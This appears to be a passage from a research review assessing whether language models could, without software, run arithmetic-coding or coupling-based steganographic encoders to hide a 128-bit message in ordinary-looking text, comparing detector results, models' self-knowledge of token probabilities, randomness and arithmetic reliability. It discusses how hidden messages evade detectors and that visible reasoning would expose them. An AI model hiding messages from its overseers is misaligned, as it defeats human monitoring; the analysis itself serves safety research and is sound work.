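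The relative entropy of 0.00195 bits for arithmetic coding is more than 30,000 times the figure that Ziegler and colleagues reported. The papers used different versions of GPT-2, calculated relative entropy in opposite directions, and probably used different precision settings, so it's hard to say which figure is more typical. Even the higher figure adds up to 0.04 bits over a 22-token text, so an observer judging whether the text hides a message would be right at most 56% of the time.

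Tests with trained detectors agree with the theory for short texts. Yan and Murawaki trained classifiers to distinguish their encoder's output from ordinary model output, and accuracy ranged from 48% to 53%. Three human judges did no better. But a text of a few dozen tokens gives a detector little evidence, and none of these tests measured what an observer could learn from a long correspondence.

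Huang and colleagues gave up some security to hide more bits. They flattened the model's distribution at each step, keeping the relative entropy within a set percentage of the step's entropy. A limit of 1% let them hide up to 20% more bits, and a limit of 5% up to 55% more in some cases. Beyond 5%, their two stronger detectors were right more than 70% of the time on 25-token texts. Without flattening, the strongest detector was right 49.8% of the time.

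Text that matches the model's distribution can still seem strange to people. Ziegler and colleagues got the lowest relative entropy at about four bits per word. But people found the text as plausible as human writing only at about one bit per word, when the encoder favoured likely tokens much more strongly than the model did. Participants in a study by Shen and colleagues judged whether sentences were likely continuations of a news article. They accepted 51% of the encoder's sentences and 67% of the real ones. Most of the rejected sentences contained factual errors, which a better model might avoid.

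All four papers on hiding messages in text used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may be more predictable, and so carry fewer bits per token, but the encoder would still need the same things at every step.

### Minimum-entropy coupling

An alternative method matches messages to tokens directly through a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs possible messages with possible tokens without changing how often each occurs. The minimum-entropy coupling has the least overall randomness, so seeing the token reveals as much as possible about the message.

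*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) gives an example in which a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and three tokens have probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. Pairing 0 with the first two tokens and 1 with the third preserves all the probabilities and lets the receiver read the bit from the token. Finding the best such pairing, or coupling, is intractable in general for large distributions, so practical versions use approximations and work through the text one token at a time.

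At each token, the program matches the next-token distribution with the current probabilities of some part of the message, then updates those probabilities. It still needs the model's full distribution and a receiver who can repeat every calculation, even though it doesn't narrow an interval. The strongest security guarantee also requires a random-looking message. If more than one message fits the text, the receiver picks the most probable one and is sometimes wrong, even when both programs run correctly.

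## Could a model run such an encoder unaided?

Probably no model with published results could run such an encoder unaided if the message is as long as 128 bits and the text has to match the model's ordinary output. Better models are most likely to overcome the difficulty with arithmetic. A less familiar obstacle is that a model working alone would have to state its own next-token probabilities, which encoding software reads directly, and ciphers don't test that ability.

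The closest thing to a direct attempt, by Motwani and colleagues in 2024, used minimum-entropy coupling rather than interval arithmetic. They could not get models to run this method, even in a toy setting where the models made up their own short lists of probabilities. They separately asked GPT-4 to couple two small distributions. It produced valid couplings for distributions with up to about ten outcomes each, but found the lowest-entropy coupling only when each had two. The researchers tried only one example of each size.

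### Why a model can't read off its own probabilities

The software that picks each token adds only that token to the text, so a model cannot read the probabilities behind the choice. If a model writes that the next word is "of" with a probability of 0.31, the "0.31" is generated text too and may be wrong.

Writing out the calculations would also change the model's next-word probabilities. The encoder needs the probabilities given only the cover text, the ordinary-looking text that carries the message, but the model's context would also contain its calculations. Once those end with "so the next word is 'of'", the model should put nearly all of its actual probability on "of". It would have to state what its probabilities would have been without the calculations.

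### What models can report about their own output

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested a much easier version of this task. The researchers gave 21 open models the start of a text and two words, asked which word was the better continuation, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those words. On Wikipedia and news text, the larger models almost always chose the right word.

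The models could have done that from a general knowledge of English, though, without access to their own probabilities. So Song and colleagues checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one trained from different random starting values. They found no advantage, even among models with more than 70 billion parameters. In a parallel test on grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 on sentences where the models differed.

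Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked ten models to name a specified word from the first ten of a reply before writing it, without any working. Accuracy ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B. Even a perfect forecaster might miss some words, because software usually picks tokens partly at random. Across the whole benchmark, models predicted themselves somewhat better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

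GPT-5.2 did well on a related test. Naphade and colleagues gave it ethical dilemmas with two options and asked it to predict, without reasoning, which one it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were.

These findings may be compatible. Naphade and colleagues didn't adjust for how similar the models were, so differences between models may explain some of the advantage. Song and colleagues make this argument about earlier work of this kind. The two teams also tested different models and abilities, and Song and colleagues say a larger closed model might pass their test.

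Neither experiment had a model state probabilities for a full list of next tokens. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on difficult science questions and found similar trends with moderate offsets. On 30 questions put to GPT-5.2, a coefficient fitted to the data was about 1.06 with stated probabilities and 0.80 with token probabilities. That may be close enough for studying a model's confidence, but an encoder needs far closer agreement, and across thousands of possible tokens rather than a few exam answers.

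GPT-4's attempts in 2024 were much cruder. Motwani and colleagues had it list a few candidate words at each step, with scores and sometimes probabilities. In one published example, the probabilities for five words were 0.19, 0.09, 0.47, 0.14 and 0.21. These add up to 1.10, and an encoder can't divide an interval into shares that total more than the whole. In another example, GPT-4's output included a warning that its numbers wouldn't match how a real language model works.

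Motwani and colleagues estimate that a model would have to simulate about 90% of the distribution, or around 1,000 words per step. Leaving out the other 10% would by itself add 0.15 bits of relative entropy per token, according to the formula for truncated lists.

A receiving model makes the problem worse because it has to reproduce the sender's numbers from the text alone. If its value for where the first token's share begins differed from the sender's by 0.01, only about the first six of the 128 bits would be reliable.

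### Random choices and calculated ones

Models are also bad at sampling from a distribution they are given. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for random numbers from 15 standard distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, the best model passed 40% of the tests and the median model passed 7%.

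One of the distributions was a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. When each sample was requested separately, eight of the models missed the target frequency by 0.27 to 0.32, about as much as a model that always answered 1 would. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports similar trouble with two-way choices. Zhao and colleagues found the problem in prose too. When they asked for descriptions of people in coats, with seven colours equally likely, Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

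Knowing the right distribution doesn't seem to help. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues told Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. An attacker succeeds 75% of the time if the choice is perfectly random, but one who had learned the patterns in Gemini 3.1 Pro's and Gemini 3.5 Flash's choices would have succeeded 99.9% of the time, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise summarizes earlier work as showing a failure of execution, not knowledge.

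A model this bad at randomness might still be able to run an encoder, because the encrypted message supplies the random choices. The model only has to find which token's share contains a given number.

Models did this quite well in a simple setting. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3-32B used it to choose among seven colours by dividing the range into seven equal parts. The number was 0.639, which lies in the fifth part, so it chose the fifth colour, purple. For choices among ten digits, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the same kind of statistical test that models had failed without a supplied number. Qwen3-32B also did well with four options of unequal probability. The tests checked overall frequencies, not individual answers, so they don't give an error rate per step. They also involved at most ten or so options, whereas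 an encoder may have to choose among thousands.

The failures do show that a model's description of a distribution can be very different from its behavior. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit from 0 to 9 with its reasoning mode off, it gave one digit a probability of 66% and another 31%. An encoder that took the instruction at face value and gave every digit 10% would have a relative entropy of at least 5.7 bits at that single choice, about a hundred times the 0.058 bits of the A, B, C example. Ordinary prose is unlikely to produce such an extreme mismatch, but the mismatch may still not be small.

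An encoder like Yan and Murawaki's also needs a stream of pseudo-random numbers that sender and receiver can both reproduce. Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a simple generator and a starting value, but no way to run the code. Qwen3-8B got the resulting digit right 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. At 97.5%, a run of 64 numbers would be error-free only about 20% of the time. Models also struggled when drawing two numbers in a row, because the generator's internal value had grown too large for them to multiply reliably.

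Finally, the model has to write the token that the calculation selected. This is apparently trivial when the model only has to name a colour after a short calculation, but GPT-4o decoded "rakibo" correctly in its working and then answered "ranker". Such substitutions should be rarer with the encoder's tokens, which will usually be plausible words rather than nonsense. Still, tokens that together hold 10% of the probability have to appear about six times in a 64-token text, and if the model replaces any of them with a likelier token, the receiver will choose the wrong share.

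### Requirements and abilities compared

This table sets each requirement against the nearest published measurement.

| What the encoder needs | Closest measured ability | What follows for an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| A secret message that looks random | GPT-4 failed every attempt at AES encryption in 2024 | Unknown for newer models. The requirement disappears if the message arrives already encrypted |
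| The probability of every possible next token | Choosing the likelier of two words, with no sign of special self-knowledge in 21 open models | Inferred: stated probabilities are too inaccurate. Unknown for full lists |
| The same probabilities at the receiving end | None | Unknown |
| Exact division of the interval | In RoundTripCodeEval, the best model encoded about 13% of inputs correctly and decoded about 2% | Measured, but with lenient scoring of encodings, some unsolvable decodings and no leading commercial models |
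| An interval that stays correct for dozens of steps | Running totals and long additions | Inferred: possible for strong reasoning models, since errors there are rare but not absent |
| The share that contains the secret number | Turning a supplied random number into one of a few options | Measured for about ten options. Unknown for thousands |
| The selected token, written exactly | Copying a decoded message from the working into the answer | Inferred: mostly reliable, with occasional swaps for likelier words |
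| Text that splits into the same tokens again | Spelling and counting the letters of a word | Unknown: neither skill shows that a model can predict where its tokenizer will split a text |

### What the arithmetic alone would cost

Suppose the message has 128 bits, each token carries 2 bits, and each token takes 15 operations, such as multiplications, comparisons and rescalings. The model then has to write 64 tokens and carry out 960 operations, nearly as many as one block of SHA-256 requires. If errors are independent and any error ruins the message, the compounding formula gives these chances of success.

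| Step reliability | Unaided sender, receiver with software | Sender and receiver both unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.006% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 38% | 15% |
| 99.99% | 91% | 83% |

The inputs are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the problem. A model that carried only 1 bit per token would need twice as many operations, which would lower the 38% to 15%.

GPT-5's results on adding up word values correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step, so the bottom row is plausible for simple operations. But the encoder also has to multiply long numbers, which models do much less reliably, and 15 operations per token is a low estimate. If the model also had to write out 300 token probabilities for each token, and each counted as a step, the total would be 20,160 steps. At 99.99% accuracy per step, the chance of success would fall to 13% for the sender alone.

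All of this takes the probabilities as given. Suppose instead that the arithmetic is perfect, but the sender and receiver must state the probabilities themselves and agree closely enough at only 90% of tokens. If any disagreement ruins the message, a 64-token message gets through about 0.1% of the time. With 99% agreement, it gets through 53% of the time. Even perfect arithmetic could therefore leave the other obstacles in place.

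### Objections

Models improve quickly and most of these measurements are already old, which is a strong objection to relying on them for arithmetic. A tenfold drop in the error rate per step raises the success rate of the sender in the example from 38% to 91%, and reasoning models have made larger gains on some tasks.

The evidence for improvement is weaker for the other requirements. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, was as easy to exploit in the server test as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training after the initial stage may even make matters worse. Gu and colleagues found that before this training, two models gave each digit a probability of between 5% and 14%, much closer to uniform than the finished versions did. Self-knowledge may still improve, but progress on arithmetic is poor evidence that it will.

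A chain of thought gives a model working memory, and without one the calculation looks hopeless. In RoundTripCodeEval, only reasoning models encoded more than 1% of inputs. At an assumed 20 tokens per operation, the example would need 19,200 tokens of working for a 64-token text. That working would include the interval and the secret bits, so anyone who can read it can see the message. Users often can't read it, but the company that runs the model normally can.

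Training might instead build the procedure into the network, so that a model needs little or no written working. This seems possible in principle. Motwani and colleagues argue that a network with enough layers could compute a hash function internally and use the result as a source of randomness, but their argument doesn't address whether training would produce such a network.

There is also slight evidence that training helps with individual requirements. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised QwQ-32B's arithmetic-coding scores, although on very few test items. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with randomly assigned words, and it became better at predicting those words when asked, without any training on such questions. A model running an encoder would need to predict its own outputs much more precisely than this, and training it to report its probabilities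 would also change them. A specially trained model might manage it one day, but that would be little evidence that models without such training could.

The effect of small errors in the probabilities depends on whether sender and receiver make the same ones. If they do, the message survives intact but the text becomes easier to detect. An average error of 0.058 bits per token was enough to make most 200-token texts detectable, so the errors have to be very small. If the two sides use different probabilities, the message is lost, though the text may still look normal. The receiver can't repair the damage by guessing, as with a misspelt word, because encryption removes the patterns that make guessing possible.

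Simpler hiding schemes avoid most of these difficulties. Motwani and colleagues distinguish methods that modify an existing text from methods that reproduce a known distribution, and they list the demanding abilities, such as simulating token probabilities, only for the second kind. But the simpler methods lack the security guarantee. They work only if the observer doesn't notice the change, whereas an interval-based encoder limits what any observer can detect. So a model's failure to run such an encoder isn't evidence that it can't hide a message in a cruder way.

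### What cipher scores do and don't predict

A high score on ciphers is weak evidence that a model could run an encoder. In a shift cipher, the model only has to keep its place in the text, use whole numbers up to 26 and apply a simple rule. It doesn't have to use its own probabilities, and one wrong letter leaves the rest of the message readable. Success with Base64 is no stronger evidence, since a model may be able to write it by remembering which letters go with which characters, without doing arithmetic on bits.

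A low cipher score is harder to interpret. A model that loses track of long procedures in general will almost certainly fail at 960 dependent operations. But many cipher failures come from trouble handling letters inside tokens, which an encoder doesn't require because it works with whole tokens and numbers. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the number version of the shift cipher but failed most of the letter version, so its cipher score would have underestimated its ability to do the same arithmetic.

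Two findings carry over fairly directly to such an encoder. Small error rates compound over any long procedure, although the independent-error formula only roughly estimates how fast. Models also sometimes replace a correct but unlikely result with a more likely one. In a cipher this usually spoils a word, but in an interval-based encoder it can corrupt the rest of the message.
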